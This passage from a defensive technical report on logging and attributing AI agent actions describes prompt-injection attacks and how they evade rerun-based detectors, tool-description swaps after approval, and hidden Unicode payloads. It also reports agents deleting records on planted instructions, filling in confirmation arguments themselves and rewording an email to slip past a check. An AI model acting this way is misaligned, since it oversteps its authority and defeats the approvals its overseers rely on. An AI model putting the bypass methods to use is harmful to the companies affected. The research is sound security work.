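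There is also less evidence for Agent-BOM. Li and colleagues reconstructed four attack scenarios in the agent framework OpenClaw but reported no detection rate or false-alarm rate. They note that the graph will be incomplete wherever a framework does not expose how it assembles the context or uses memory. A company building its own agent could therefore start with the transfer records and generate a graph from their segment identifiers when an investigation needs one.

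## Recording whose instructions the agent followed

The records described so far would show that the attacker's email was in the context when the assistant sent the bank-details sheet. They would also list 13 other emails, the manager's request and the sheet itself. An ordinary run doesn't show which of these led the assistant to send the sheet, because the model works out each tool call from the whole context at once and returns only the result.

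The harness can copy the other fields from data it already handles, but it has to estimate whose instructions the agent followed. It can compare the action with the user's task, rerun the agent without part of its context, trace the values in the tool call, or store the model's own explanation.

### Influence and authority

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Alice but does not give her account number, so the agent looks it up with a banking tool. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to separate what shaped an action from who authorised it. The payment depends on the tool's result, but the user authorised it by choosing Alice. If text planted in the result makes the agent pay Mallory instead, the payment again depends on the result, but nobody authorised it.

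To say whose instructions the agent followed, an investigator needs to know what influenced the agent and who had the authority to instruct it. An experiment on the model can measure influence but not authority, which depends on the user's request and the company's rules.

### Comparing the action with the user's task

The easiest check is whether the action fits the request. In the simplest version, a model reads the request before any outside text arrives and lists the tools the task should need. *BekchiAI* (Toruk, 2026) describes a monitoring platform that compares such a plan with the tools the agent called and reports any that were unplanned or missing. For the manager's request, the plan would probably contain only a mail search, so opening a shared document and sending mail would both count as unplanned. Toruk gives no detection rate for this comparison.

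*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a stricter version, which blocks every tool outside the list, on AgentDojo. With GPT-4o, the filter cut the share of successful attacks from 16.1% to 2.3%, but the agent completed only 66.0% of ordinary tasks, down from 80.4%. With two other models, the filter removed nearly every tool and the agents completed 4.1% of tasks. A company could raise an alert instead of blocking the call, but a list that omits nearly every tool would raise one on almost every task. An attacker can also use only tools on the list. If the manager had asked her assistant to deal with the week's supplier emails, the list would have included the tool for sending mail.

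A model can judge an action by its purpose as well as by the tool used. *PromptSleuth* (2025) has a model summarise each task it finds in two to five words and decide whether that task is related to the user's. For an email assistant, "send email" counts as related and "send API token" does not. The result depends on how the model words the summary. In the mail example, "send email" would let the attacker's request through, while "send bank details" probably would not.

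Filters that ignore the user's task are easier to fool with ordinary business language. PromptArmor, a filter that asks a model to find and delete injections, judges each tool result without knowing the task, according to *MetaPI* (2026), which rebuilds several defences for a new benchmark. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planted text that got past PromptArmor by presenting the copying of all Slack messages to an outside site as part of a company's onboarding protocol, like the invented finance policy in the mail example. Comparing the text with the user's task would have had a better chance of catching the attack, because the user had only asked the agent to add a new colleague to some channels.

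*AgentWatcher* (2026) gives a monitoring model the user's task and the suspicious text. One of its rules flags any text containing instructions to the agent that go beyond that task. Ahad and colleagues tested it on 24 pairs of actions, each with one authorised and one unauthorised action. When the outside text agreed with the user, it flagged 21 of the unauthorised actions and 4 of the authorised ones. When the outside text conflicted with the user, it flagged all 48 actions. In the mail example, a monitor like this might flag the assistant's accurate summary along with the message to the attacker. An analyst would learn that hostile text was present, but not which action the agent took because of it.

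### Removing a segment and running the agent again

A more direct test is to rerun the agent without a suspect segment, much as Cai and colleagues' tool does. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, define the influence of a segment *s* on a tool call *a* as:

influence = log P(*a* given the full context) − log P(*a* given the context without *s*)

P is the probability that the model produces that call. A score of zero means the segment made no difference, and a positive score means it made the call more likely. Kim and colleagues also divide the score by the length of the call, so scores for long and short calls are comparable.

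Most commercial providers do not let customers score a chosen output in this way. An investigator can instead run the model several times with the segment and several times without it, and count how often it proposes the call each way. The harness only needs to record the proposed call, so nothing is sent. The investigator must also decide what counts as the same call. In the mail example, a sensible definition is an email to the same outside address with the same sheet attached, whatever its wording.

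The numbers below are invented. They assume that each rerun starts just before the assistant sent the sheet.

| Segment removed | Reruns that send the sheet | Estimated influence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 of 20 | |
| Attacker's email | 0 of 20 | 3.6 |
| Another supplier's email | 16 of 20 | 0.1 |
| Manager's request | 8 of 20 | 0.7 |
| Bank-details sheet | 0 of 20 | 3.6 |

Zero has no logarithm, so these estimates add half a success to each count and one run to each total. The estimated probability is 17.5/21, or 0.83, with the attacker's email and 0.5/21, or 0.02, without it. The first is 35 times the second, and the natural logarithm of 35 is about 3.6.

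Twenty reruns give only a rough estimate. If the assistant would really send the sheet 14% of the time without the email, there would still be about a 5% chance that it never sent it in 20 reruns. Even then, the email would have made the assistant about six times as likely to send the sheet, so the conclusion would hold.

The last row of the table matters more. The sheet contains no instructions, but it scores as highly as the attacker's email because the assistant cannot attach a file it has not found. An investigator who looked only at the scores could not tell which of the two had directed the assistant.

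### The cost of reruns

Testing *k* segments with *n* reruns each takes *n* × (*k* + 1) model calls, including *n* runs with the full context. The 14 emails, the sheet and the manager's request make 16 segments, so explaining one action with 20 reruns each would take 340 calls. That is practical after an alert, but a company checking 10,000 such actions a day would need 3.4 million calls daily.

An investigator can use fewer calls by removing half of the emails at once, then repeating this on the half that contains the responsible one. Finding one email among 14 takes about four rounds, or 100 calls including the baseline. This works only if a single email is responsible.

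When probabilities are available, each version of the context needs scoring only once, so the same test takes 17 passes. Kim and colleagues run these passes as one batch on a small open model, Gemma-3-12B, instead of the agent's own model. They cite earlier work in which the scores of models differing tenfold in size had a correlation of 0.94. In their own tests, small models with more than 12 billion parameters worked nearly as well as the ideal.

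### Where a rerun can mislead

Removing one segment at a time can fail if two segments make the same request. If the attacker had sent two emails quoting the invented policy, the assistant might still send the sheet with either one removed, so both would score close to zero. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could weaken the signal by splitting the influence over several segments. An investigator who suspects this should remove all the outside emails together.

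The agent's own text can also preserve the attacker's instruction. If the assistant wrote "finance policy requires verification" before opening the sheet, that sentence stays in the context after the email is removed. Kim and colleagues remove suspicious segments and then replace the reasoning that followed them with a placeholder. When they skipped the second step, the average share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.29% to 1.75%. The increase is small, but it shows that an investigator should remove the reasoning as well as the email.

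An agent rerun from the beginning may also search in a different order or combine two steps, and the investigator could mistake these changes for effects of the missing segment. He and colleagues avoid this by keeping the agent's earlier actions fixed and rerunning only the next step. In the mail example, this method does not show that the attacker's email also led the assistant to open the sheet, so an investigator should test that earlier step separately.

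### Detectors built on reruns

Several research systems rerun the agent while it works and block or clean up suspicious actions. They differ in what they change in the second run.

MELON, a system by Zhu and colleagues, runs the agent a second time with the user's request hidden, a method known as masked re-execution. The second run receives the tool results and a neutral prompt to summarise them and carry out any instructions they contain. If it makes a call similar to one in the real run, MELON attributes that call to outside text rather than to the user. For emails, it compares the recipients and ignores the content. The second run may make a call earlier than the real one does, so MELON stores the second run's calls from previous steps.

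AttriGuard, a system from He et al., keeps the user's request and rewrites the outside text so that it gives information but no instructions. It turns command-like data into plain sentences, changes "you should send the report" into a statement about what the text contains, and in its strictest setting weakens claims that an action is necessary. If the agent no longer proposes the original tool call after the rewrite, the system blocks that call. If the agent proposes the same tool with different arguments, a second model decides whether the original call fits the user's task.

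This rewriting could distinguish between the two high-scoring segments in the mail example. The assistant would probably still send the sheet if the harness reworded the sheet's contents, but it would be less likely to if the harness turned the email into a statement that the supplier claims a policy exists.

CausalArmor, Kim and colleagues' system, removes one segment at a time to measure its influence on the agent's choice. When an outside segment has more influence than the user's request, the system cleans that segment and has the agent choose again.

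| System | Successful attacks, fixed wording | Successful attacks, adapted wording | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | 0.3% | 82% | About twice the model calls |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 6.6% | About three times the running time |
| CausalArmor | Near zero | 3.7%, against 88.9% with no defence | About 1.4 times the running time |

He and colleagues ran the tests behind the first two rows with Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the fixed attacks, an undefended agent failed 16.9% of the time. For the adapted attacks, they gave an automated attacker a description of the defence, feedback on which calls it had blocked, and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. With 500 attempts, the success rate against MELON rose to 90% and the rate against AttriGuard stayed the same. AttriGuard is their own system, but other researchers also broke masked re-execution. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports a 76% success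 rate against it on another model, even when the attacker had no explicit knowledge of the defence.

An attacker can evade masked re-execution by writing text that works only when the user's real request is present. The agent then does nothing suspicious in the run where that request is hidden, so there is nothing to match. In the mail example, the email's invented policy already contains such a condition, because it applies to anyone "preparing a supplier report". Zhu and colleagues also list 66 attacks that their system missed even though the attacks had not been adapted in this way. In nearly three-quarters of them, the harm was in the agent's answer to the user, but the system checks only tool calls.

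Every attack that beat AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. Attackers only had to mention that the site had more information, and the agent treated the visit as a normal part of its research. But ShadowLeak showed that a link visited for research can carry stolen data.

The figures for CausalArmor come from different tests, so they are not directly comparable. The adapted attacks came from DoomArena, a benchmark in which the attacker can read the conversation and tailor the attack text to it. An attacker who knows how the detector works is a harder test. Kim and colleagues advise companies to keep the small scoring model secret, because an attacker could practise against a copy of it.

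Agents in late 2026 run on newer models than most of these tests used, so the success rates may not carry over. The reasons for the failures probably still apply, since they concern what each rerun can reveal.

### How influence scores treat legitimate work

Influence scores can also mistake legitimate work for an attack. Ahad and colleagues wrote 24 cases in which the agent took exactly the action the user had authorised. They changed only whether a needed value, such as Alice's account number, came from the user's request or from a legitimate tool. Code for Kim and colleagues' method was not available, so Ahad and colleagues rebuilt the score from the paper and used two scoring models, Llama and Gemma.

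Under both models, all 24 cases looked more like an attack when the value came from the tool. Unauthorised actions, such as paying Mallory, scored even worse, but on average, moving the value to the tool changed the score about twice as much as switching to an unauthorised action did.

With the threshold set where outside text outweighs the user's request, the two models caught 75% and 92% of the unauthorised actions, but also flagged 43% and 55% of the harmless cases. Thresholds strict enough to remove every false alarm caught only 25% and 37.5%. The researchers designed these cases to be difficult, so the rates do not predict what a company would see. Harmless actions are often influenced mainly by something other than the user's request, though. In 29 actions from harmless benchmark tasks, the user's request was the main influence in 75% of cases where the user had supplied the value,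 and in 17% of cases where the agent had to look it up.

A false alarm does little harm in CausalArmor, because the system cleans the text and lets the agent continue, but on a security team someone has to read each one.

Ahad and colleagues also tested AttriGuard on their matched cases. It blocked 47% of authorised actions and 36% of unauthorised ones, but the difference was too uncertain to show that it treated either group more strictly. Unauthorised calls more often appeared unchanged in the second run, and those calls passed without reaching the model that checks them against the task. AttriGuard did better in a separate test on 14 natural tasks with conflicting outside text, where the unauthorised result occurred in 2 of 70 runs with it and 17 of 70 without it.

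### Tracing argument values to their source

Tracing arguments takes less compute than rerunning the agent. The harness searches the segment records for each value in a tool call and stores the identifiers of the segments that contain it. For the message to the attacker, it would find the outside address only in seg-11, which is the attacker's email, and the attached sheet in seg-19. The segment table in the previous section labels seg-11 as text that may inform the agent but not instruct it. A recipient that appears only in such a segment is a much more specific signal than a new recipient alone.

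The search does not need a model, so nobody can change its results with persuasive text. It can also catch host names that closely resemble trusted ones. Toruk's platform builds a list of trusted hosts from the agent's plan and its approved web visits, then checks every host the agent contacts. It labels an unknown host an imposter if changing one or two characters in its name would produce the name of a trusted host.

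Values from outside are often legitimate, as Alice's account number was, so flagging all of them would cause false alarms. Ahad and colleagues cite two other security systems whose designers noticed that harmless actions can take all their arguments from retrieved text. A company can reduce these false alarms by exempting values that come from a trusted lookup, as Kekatos and colleagues' rules do.

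Exact matching also misses values that the model has changed. It would not connect ShadowLeak's encoded string to the personal data inside it, although it would still find the attacker's web address in the email. Nor does it help when an action's arguments are all ordinary. If the attacker had persuaded the assistant to delete the supplier's earlier invoices, every file name would have come from the company's own systems.

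### The model's stated reason

Many agents write a short explanation before a tool call, and some models produce longer reasoning first. The harness should store both if it receives them, because they take little storage and can save an investigator hours. For example, if the assistant wrote that finance policy required it to send the sheet for verification, a search for "verification" would lead the investigator to the attacker's email.

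However, He and colleagues warn against relying on a model to explain its own actions, since a hijacked model can produce a plausible justification for them. An attacker can also supply the justification by planting text that says, for example, that the manager approved the transfer last week, which the assistant might repeat as its reason. An explanation that cites an outside email is therefore useful evidence against that email, but one that cites the user doesn't show that the user agreed, so the investigator should check it against the user's own messages.

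A model's written reasoning can also omit what influenced its answer. In experiments where researchers slip a hint into a question, models often use the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. In addition, commercial providers in 2026 commonly return only a summary of the reasoning, or none. A summary may omit the only mention of the attacker's email, and the customer cannot check it against the original.

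Defences can also destroy this evidence. Kim and colleagues' placeholder stops the attacker's idea from spreading, but they note that it can make problems harder to debug. A company that uses such a defence should store the original reasoning outside the context before the harness replaces it.

### When the user hands over the decision

Sometimes it is unclear whose instructions the agent followed. If the manager had said "do what the supplier's email says", she would formally have approved the attacker's instruction. Zhu and colleagues' system raised false alarms on 9.3% of harmless tasks. In all nine cases, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. The researchers reasonably argue that these cases are real security risks, but an analyst would still have to close the alert if the list was harmless.

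He and colleagues exclude such tasks from their tests. They argue that if a user asks the agent to complete the to-do list in a file, anyone who can edit the file can add an item, and the agent would be right to follow it. They do include requests where outside text affects which of a limited set of actions the agent takes. In their example, a user asks the agent to read a web page and email Alice if it is in English, or Bob if it is not. The page's language may determine whether the email goes to Alice or Bob, but an email to Carol would still be an attack.

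Other documents can contain legitimate instructions even though the user never mentions them. A developer who asks a coding agent to build a project expects it to follow the project's build instructions. Removing those instructions would change nearly every command, so they would have a very high influence score. The prompt injection in the AgentSight test used the same route by presenting the theft of a system file as another build step. To tell the two apart, a model or an analyst has to judge what the user would have accepted as part of a build.

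A company can make these cases easier by recording the limits of the handover when it happens. If a manager tells the agent to "do what the supplier's email says", the harness could record which email she meant and which actions the agent may take because of it. It could then ask her before the agent does anything else, such as sending a restricted file outside the company. Answering would take her a few seconds, and her answer would be better evidence of authority than any estimate.

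### What to store

It is better to store each piece of evidence about which instruction the agent followed with the method that produced it, and to keep these estimates apart from facts such as the time and recipient. A single field naming the instruction would hide how uncertain the answer is. The record for the message to the attacker could look like this:

| Evidence | Entry in the mail example | When to collect it |
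|---|---|---|
| Fit with the task | Sending a file outside is not part of summarising emails | Before each sensitive call |
| Sources of the arguments | Recipient only in seg-11, attachment in seg-19 | Before each sensitive call |
| Handover by the user | None | When the user makes the request |
| Stated reason | Cites a finance policy that appears only in seg-11 | During the run, if available |
| Influence | 17 of 20 reruns with seg-11, 0 of 20 without | After an alert |
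| Conclusion | Followed seg-11 without authority, with the analyst's name | After the investigation |

Sensitive calls are those that send, delete, pay or change permissions. The first two checks need at most one short model call each time, so a company can run them on every sensitive call. Reruns need the stored context, the tool descriptions and the exact model version. Providers retire and update models, so an investigator should do the reruns soon after the alert. The investigator needs to repeat them a few times even with the model's randomness turned down, because He and colleagues still saw results vary.

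The record should also show whether each check ran. In the version of AttriGuard that Ahad and colleagues tested, blocking one call could leave the next batch of calls unchecked. Of 168 sensitive calls, 18 ran unchecked in this way, and two of those carried out the unauthorised action. Without entries for the skipped checks, an analyst could easily assume that those calls had passed.

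## Recording tool calls and the authority behind them

The checks in the previous section depend on a full record of each tool call. For example, an investigator can trace an outside address to the attacker's email only if the harness stored the address. The record also has to show whose permission the agent used. The table lists eight fields that cover the call and the permission, with invented values for the assistant's message to the attacker.

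| Field | Entry in the mail example | Attack the field can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and server | Mail send, on the company's mail connector | A hostile server that copies a trusted tool's name |
| Description hash | 77d0…, unchanged since approval | A tool description changed after approval |
| Arguments | Outside address, subject, text, attachment seg-19 | Data leaving in an unexpected argument or to a strange address |
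| Result | "Sent", with a message number | A tool that returns hostile instructions |
| Approval and its uses | Standing permission to send mail, 212th use | Reuse of an approval that someone gave for another purpose |
| Agent identity | The purchasing assistant | Another program acting through the manager's account |
| Human principal | The purchasing manager | A call made for nobody, or for the wrong person |
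| Outside effect | The matching entry in the mail gateway's log | A tool that did more or less than it reported |

In the mail example, only the address and the attachment look wrong. Several other fields matter more when the attack comes through the tool itself.

### A tool description changed after approval

An agent chooses its tools by reading their descriptions. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the server that offers a tool supplies its name, description and list of arguments, and the harness copies all three into the model's context. Whoever controls the server can therefore add instructions to that context.

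Microsoft (2026) describes how this could work against a finance team whose agent uses an outside tool to check suppliers' bank details.

1. After the company has approved the tool, a developer changes its description. The name and the summary that users see stay the same. The new text tells the agent to fetch the last 30 unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to its call, supposedly to help detect fraud.
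2. The server delivers the new description, which takes effect without another review.
3. An analyst asks a routine question about a supplier. The agent collects the invoices and passes the summary to the tool in an additional argument.
4. The tool returns a believable "validated" result and sends the summary to the attacker.

Microsoft presents this as a pattern seen in 2026 and names no victim. In the tool-call record, the description hash would change before any data left. The arguments would then contain invoices that a check of bank details does not need, though the result would look normal. The final transfer happens on the attacker's server, so the stored arguments would be the company's best evidence of what it had lost.

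The harness has to compute the hash again for every call. According to *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for securing tool definitions, MCP clients typically do not fetch and verify a definition again once the user has approved the tool. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) showed the consequence in the code editor Cursor, which remembered only the name of an approved MCP configuration. An attacker with access to a shared project could get a harmless command approved and later replace it with one that gave control of the victim's computer. The new command ran silently whenever the victim opened the project. Since an update in July 2025, even adding a space to the configuration triggers a new approval prompt.

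An MCP server can announce that its tools have changed, but the announcement only prompts the client to fetch the new list. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, 2026) tested eight ways of planting text through an MCP server and found that the protocol never forced a new approval. Only one of the eight changed a definition after approval, so the result mainly confirms that the protocol has no re-approval step. Individual products can add one, as Cursor did.

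Rashidi also found that the approval window may not show what the model receives. Unicode includes "tag" characters that common programs do not display, so an instruction written in them is invisible to the person approving the tool but reaches the model intact. The harness should therefore compute the hash from the exact text it sends to the model. As with segments, it should also keep the text so someone can check whether a change was legitimate.

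A matching hash doesn't prove that the tool still behaves the same way. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, includes servers whose code changes, or whose traffic goes to a new address, while the tool's interface stays the same. *MCPGuard* (2025) describes a hostile server that registers a tool under the same name as a legitimate one, which the client may then call by mistake. The record should identify the server as well as the tool. For a server on the company's own machines, it can also include a hash of the server's program. For a server run by someone else, the company can only compare what the tool received, what it returned and what changed afterwards.

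### Arguments, results and effects

*Auditable Agents* distinguishes between recording that an action happened and recording enough to reconstruct it. If a log lists every database call an agent made but omits the queries and the data returned, an auditor can't find out what the agent learned.

Missing fields can also make a rule impossible to check. Suppose a company requires approval before an agent emails a file to an outsider. If the log has no approval field, an auditor can't tell whether the agent broke the rule, however many other events the log contains. *Auditable Agents* calls such a rule undecidable.

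The harness should record refused and failed calls too. In an example from the same paper, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent tries again with different wording, and a person approves the second version. A log of only completed actions would contain the approved email but no sign that the agent had reworded it to get past the check.

The record needs a separate field for a tool call's outside effect because the result a tool returns may not match what happened. A mail tool may return "sent" for a message that the mail gateway later blocks. If the record includes the message ID, an investigator can find the exact entry in the gateway's log without comparing timestamps.

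### Who approved the call

A log entry marked "approved" is of little use unless it also names who approved the call. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of 41 open-source harnesses and toolkits for building agents. In 32 of them, including 16 of the 25 finished applications, an ordinary MCP tool call needs no approval by default. They also estimated that 90% of tools that can do lasting damage, such as deleting records or moving money, have no confirmation step on the server, with a plausible range of 82% to 95% because of sampling uncertainty.

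Some servers do ask the user, through a question that the harness must relay. Yao and colleagues found 168 tools that do this by default, but 130 of them still run if the harness cannot relay the question. Most of the 130 then accept a confirmation argument such as "confirm=true", which the model can fill in itself.

One experiment tested whether models would supply a confirmation argument during an attack when the user had not confirmed the action. The user asked an agent to list some notes and delete an old draft, and the list contained a planted instruction to delete the tax records as well. Four of the five low-cost models deleted the tax records in 479 of 960 runs, and the fifth never did. On a server that required the confirmation argument, models that attempted the deletion supplied it in 127 of 169 cases, although the planted text had not mentioned it. A log of the arguments alone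 would seem to show that someone had confirmed each of those deletions.

The approval field should record whether the decision came from a person, a fixed rule, a second model, the agent itself or nobody. Existing products differ on this. VS Code prompts the user before most MCP calls, Codex CLI decides whether to prompt based on the risk the tool declares, and Qwen Code leaves the decision to a classifier model.

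More prompts would close much of the gap but might make users take each one less seriously. If every harness asked before running any tool not marked as safe, the share of pairings of an application with a destructive tool that had no enforced approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. Users would also face many more prompts about harmless tools. Among tools that Yao and colleagues' software had flagged as possibly destructive but that were not, the share that triggered a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. People who see that many prompts tend to grant permanent permission.

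The use count records how many actions have relied on such a permission. In the mail example, an investigator who sees "212th use" can infer that the manager agreed to let the assistant send mail in general and probably never saw this message. An approval for a single payment should be used only once, so a second use is a reason for an alert. The record should also include the arguments the person saw when approving, so that a rule can compare them with the arguments the harness used.

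### How directories identify agents

The agent identity and human principal fields depend on the company's directory, the system that holds its accounts. Microsoft's directory, Entra, now issues separate identities to agents. Compass Security (2026), which tested the feature over about two weeks, describes three main parts. A blueprint is a template that holds the credentials, such as a password or certificate. An agent identity is the account an agent acts through, and it holds the permissions. An agent can also have a user account, which behaves much like an employee's.

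To sign in, the blueprint uses its own credential to get a temporary token for one of its agent identities, then exchanges it for a token that grants access to the target system. According to Microsoft, an agent working for a signed-in user receives a token for that user, while an autonomous agent receives one in its own name. An autonomous agent's token therefore can't supply a value for the human principal field. The directory names a sponsor, whom Microsoft makes accountable for the agent's purpose, and an owner, who handles technical administration. The sponsor is a sensible contact for an unattended agent, but the record shouldn't imply that the sponsor requested each action.

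An agent identity in a log shows which account acted but not which program was using it. Anyone with a blueprint's credential can act as any agent created from that blueprint. Compass Security demonstrated this by taking over the account of a blueprint's owner, adding a password to the blueprint and signing in as its agent. The agent had permission to assign roles, which the testers used to make the owner's account a global administrator, the most powerful role in the directory. Microsoft does not allow agents to hold that role. An investigator who suspects an agent should therefore check both the agent's activity and recent changes to its blueprint's credentials.

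It is less clear how reliably the logs mark agents. Microsoft's documentation of its sign-in and audit logs describes one field for the type of agent and another for its blueprint. But Microsoft writes in an FAQ that audit logs do not distinguish agents by default, and that administrators should look up each identifier or join the entries to the sign-in log. In Graeber's tests, described earlier, an agent's action carried the label "notAgentic". A company should run a test action and check which fields are filled in its own logs.

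*Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026) reports that every agent managed through Microsoft's Agent 365 product gets one of these identities, along with sign-in logs and a risk score. These features may need an extra licence. Defender does not monitor Microsoft 365 Copilot itself in this way, and Copilot's activity appears in a separate audit log.

### Which events belong to one request

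Logs can identify the correct agent and user without showing whether the user requested a particular action. Suppose that on Friday the manager also asks her assistant to send the bank-details sheet to the company's auditor. The logs would then show one user, one agent, an opened sheet and two outgoing messages. An investigator who saw the message to the attacker might think it was part of the manager's request.

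Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, analyse this problem. They work for Splunk, which Cisco owns and which sells a SIEM. They define a delegation as a lasting grant of authority from a user or service to an agent, which may cover many actions and outlive any single run. Their model has five parts:

- *E* is the set of recorded events.
- *R*<sub>causal</sub> is the set of links showing which event led to which, as in a trace, the linked record of one run.
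- *attr* holds each event's details, such as the actor, action, resource, outcome and time.
- *D* is the set of delegations.
- *R*<sub>auth</sub> assigns each event to the delegation it belongs to.

An ordinary log contains the first three. Mishra and Sharad state in Proposition 2.1 that if no event detail encodes the delegation, two different versions of *R*<sub>auth</sub> can produce the same log. Nobody can then recover the true version from the log alone.

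They illustrate this with six events, spread over two traces, from one agent working under two delegations. The last column of the table is an addition, explained below.

| Event | Trace | Grouped by trace | Another possible grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file in Drive | A | Delegation 1 | Delegation 1 |
| Read a message in Slack | B | Delegation 2 | Delegation 1 |
| Read another file in Drive | A | Delegation 1 | Delegation 2 |
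| Read a page in Confluence | B | Delegation 2 | Delegation 2 |
| Post a message in Slack | B | Delegation 2 | Delegation 1 |
| Write a file in Drive | A | Delegation 1 | Delegation 2 |

Mishra and Sharad contrast grouping by trace with grouping by tool, which assigns every Drive event to delegation 1. But all the Drive events in their example are in trace A and all the others are in trace B, so both methods give the same answer. The last column shows a different grouping, in which the agent reads a file and a Slack message and posts a reply for one delegation, then reads another file and a Confluence page and writes a document for the other. The log would be the same for either grouping.

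The general proof covers any log with at least two events and no field that depends on which delegation an event belongs to. If there were two delegations, the events could be assigned to delegation 1 and delegation 2 in more than one way, with at least one event each, and the log would be the same every time. Six events can be split between two delegations in 31 ways, if each delegation has at least one event and their order is ignored.

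This result is nearly true by definition, since it assumes that the log omits the information an investigator wants. It also doesn't account for how likely each grouping is. If the assistant handled the auditor's request on Monday and the summary on Friday, the timestamps would separate them well enough. Guessing the correct grouping becomes difficult when an agent handles several tasks at once, retries failed steps or passes work to other agents.

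A session or task number may be enough for a simple agent that handles one request per session, but Mishra and Sharad give three reasons why it fails for others. Sub-agents running in separate systems start their own sessions, so one delegation acquires several unrelated numbers. Retries can do the same. A plain number also cannot show that one agent passed part of its authority to another, so a search for the original task would miss the sub-agent's actions. In a long chat session, the manager may also make several unrelated requests under one number.

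### A delegation identifier assigned at a gateway

Mishra and Sharad propose recording the delegation while the agent acts. Their design puts a gateway between the agent and its tools.

1. It creates an identifier for each delegation and ties it to the authenticated user or service and the time of issue.
2. It attaches the identifier to every tool call under that delegation, including calls by sub-agents.
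3. It translates each tool's own operation names into a shared vocabulary, whose required core is "read", "write", "share" and "invoke".
4. If a call arrives without a delegation, it records the delegation as unknown. A blank field could mean either that there was no delegation or that the logging had failed.

When an agent hands work to a sub-agent, the new delegation can have its own identifier and a link to the parent delegation. An investigator who searches for the manager's request then also finds everything the sub-agents did for it. The published schema makes the parent link optional, but a company that uses sub-agents should require it.

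The shared vocabulary lets one query cover many tools. A file download and a document view both become "read", and adding a collaborator becomes "share". Optional fields record the resource's type and sensitivity label, and whether the action crossed the company's boundary. The schema leaves out prompts, arguments and results, so the tool-call record is still needed.

The gateway can check that an identifier belongs to the manager. But if her assistant is working on two of her requests at once, the gateway probably has to rely on the harness to attach the right identifier to each call. A faulty or compromised harness could attach the wrong one.

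Grouping events by delegation can reveal when an agent goes beyond its task. In Mishra and Sharad's example, a user asks for a summary of fourth-quarter sales. The agent reads the sales spreadsheet and searches customer records, which is reasonable. It then reads a table of employees' pay and shares a detailed breakdown in a widely read Slack channel. Mishra and Sharad call it drift when an agent starts using new kinds of tool, action or resource, or more sensitive data, without anyone widening its authority. Their suggested detector builds a baseline from the delegation's early events and flags any later high-impact action that falls outside it without a new approval.

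In the mail example, the detector's baseline would come from the ordinary emails the assistant had read. Opening a restricted sheet and sharing it outside would both be new, and the manager approved neither. The detector would not need access to the attacker's text. However, the same pattern would appear if the manager had asked the assistant to find the sheet and send it to the auditor, and an attack that acted at once would become part of the baseline. Mishra and Sharad propose using drift to prompt human review, but did not measure how often it catches attacks or raises false alarms.

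### The experiment

They did test how well conventional logs can reconstruct delegations. A simulator generated activity for 10,000 users and 100,000 agents in three workloads: parallel reads across several tools, groups of cooperating agents, and tasks with many retries. Between 60% and 80% of events carried a trace identifier. The researchers compared three ways of grouping events without a delegation identifier:

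- by trace, or by session or task where there was no trace;
- by time, using the best window out of five seconds, 30 seconds and two minutes;
- by a combination of traces, time, user, agent and tool, which they consider closest to current SIEM practice.

Ambiguity is the number of groupings that fit the log. Recall is the share of a delegation's events that the method grouped together. Each cell gives the median of both, with the fifth-percentile recall in brackets, so about 95% of delegations had at least that recall.

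| Workload | By trace | By time window | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reads | 1 grouping, 6% recall (3%) | 169 groupings, 100% recall (79%) | 1,543 groupings, 100% recall (100%) |
| Cooperating agents | 1 grouping, 100% recall (50%) | 10,856 groupings, 100% recall (100%) | 107,718 groupings, 100% recall (100%) |
| Many retries | 1 grouping, 4% recall (3%) | 130 groupings, 100% recall (68%) | 1,107 groupings, 100% recall (100%) |

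The figures above come from the paper's results table, which conflicts with its text. The text reports 10,856 groupings for the trace method and 79% recall for the combined method, but the table lists both figures for the time window. This matters because the paper cites the 79% as evidence that even the best conventional method is unreliable. According to the table, however, the combined method found all the events of nearly every delegation.

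High recall alone doesn't make a grouping useful. Putting every event of the day into one group would also give perfect recall, and the paper doesn't report how many unrelated events each group contained. The combined method's very high ambiguity suggests that it leaves an investigator with many possible answers. The trace method gives one answer, but that answer usually omits most of the delegation. In the workload with parallel reads, a typical delegation was spread over 35 separate chains of events.

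The gateway method's perfect score on both measures is guaranteed by design, because the gateway records the delegation for each event it handles and the method only has to read that record back. The researchers set the simulated gateway to receive only about 80% of tool calls, and the score excludes the rest. The useful findings are therefore about the conventional methods, and they depend on a workload designed as a stress test.

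In a smaller test with real tool calls, the extra fields increased the size of each event from 341 to 588 bytes and added at most 0.29 milliseconds to 95% of calls. Mishra and Sharad also counted the steps, such as joining two logs or matching user names, needed to write typical investigation queries. By their own estimate, these queries took 5 to 14 steps with conventional logs and 1 to 3 with their records.

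### What the identifier leaves out

Mishra and Sharad do not claim to detect intent. If a planted email steers an agent, the gateway assigns the resulting action to the user's delegation, because the agent used that authority. In the mail example, the message to the attacker would appear under the manager's request for a summary. That record would be accurate and would rule out the auditor's request as an explanation. To see that the message did not fit the task, an investigator would also need the wording of the request, which the schema does not include. A company should store that wording, or a pointer to it, with the delegation.

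The design also misses actions that bypass the gateway. The researchers argue that a company can detect these gaps by noticing when a tool on its list produces no events during a delegation. But a general assistant leaves most of its tools unused on any given task, so a lack of events is weak evidence of a bypass. A better check is to compare the gateway's records with each service's own log, as with a hosted assistant's export.

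A dishonest employee could also split one harmful task into many small delegations, none of which would look unusual on its own. For example, the employee could have the agent read ten sensitive documents under ten separate requests and share them under an eleventh. Mishra and Sharad point out that all eleven would still carry the same user's name, so an analyst can add up that person's activity or look for an unusual number of short delegations. Both checks work only if the gateway took the name from an authenticated sign-in, because an agent that can supply the name itself could assign the actions to a colleague.

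## What today's logging standards and products expose

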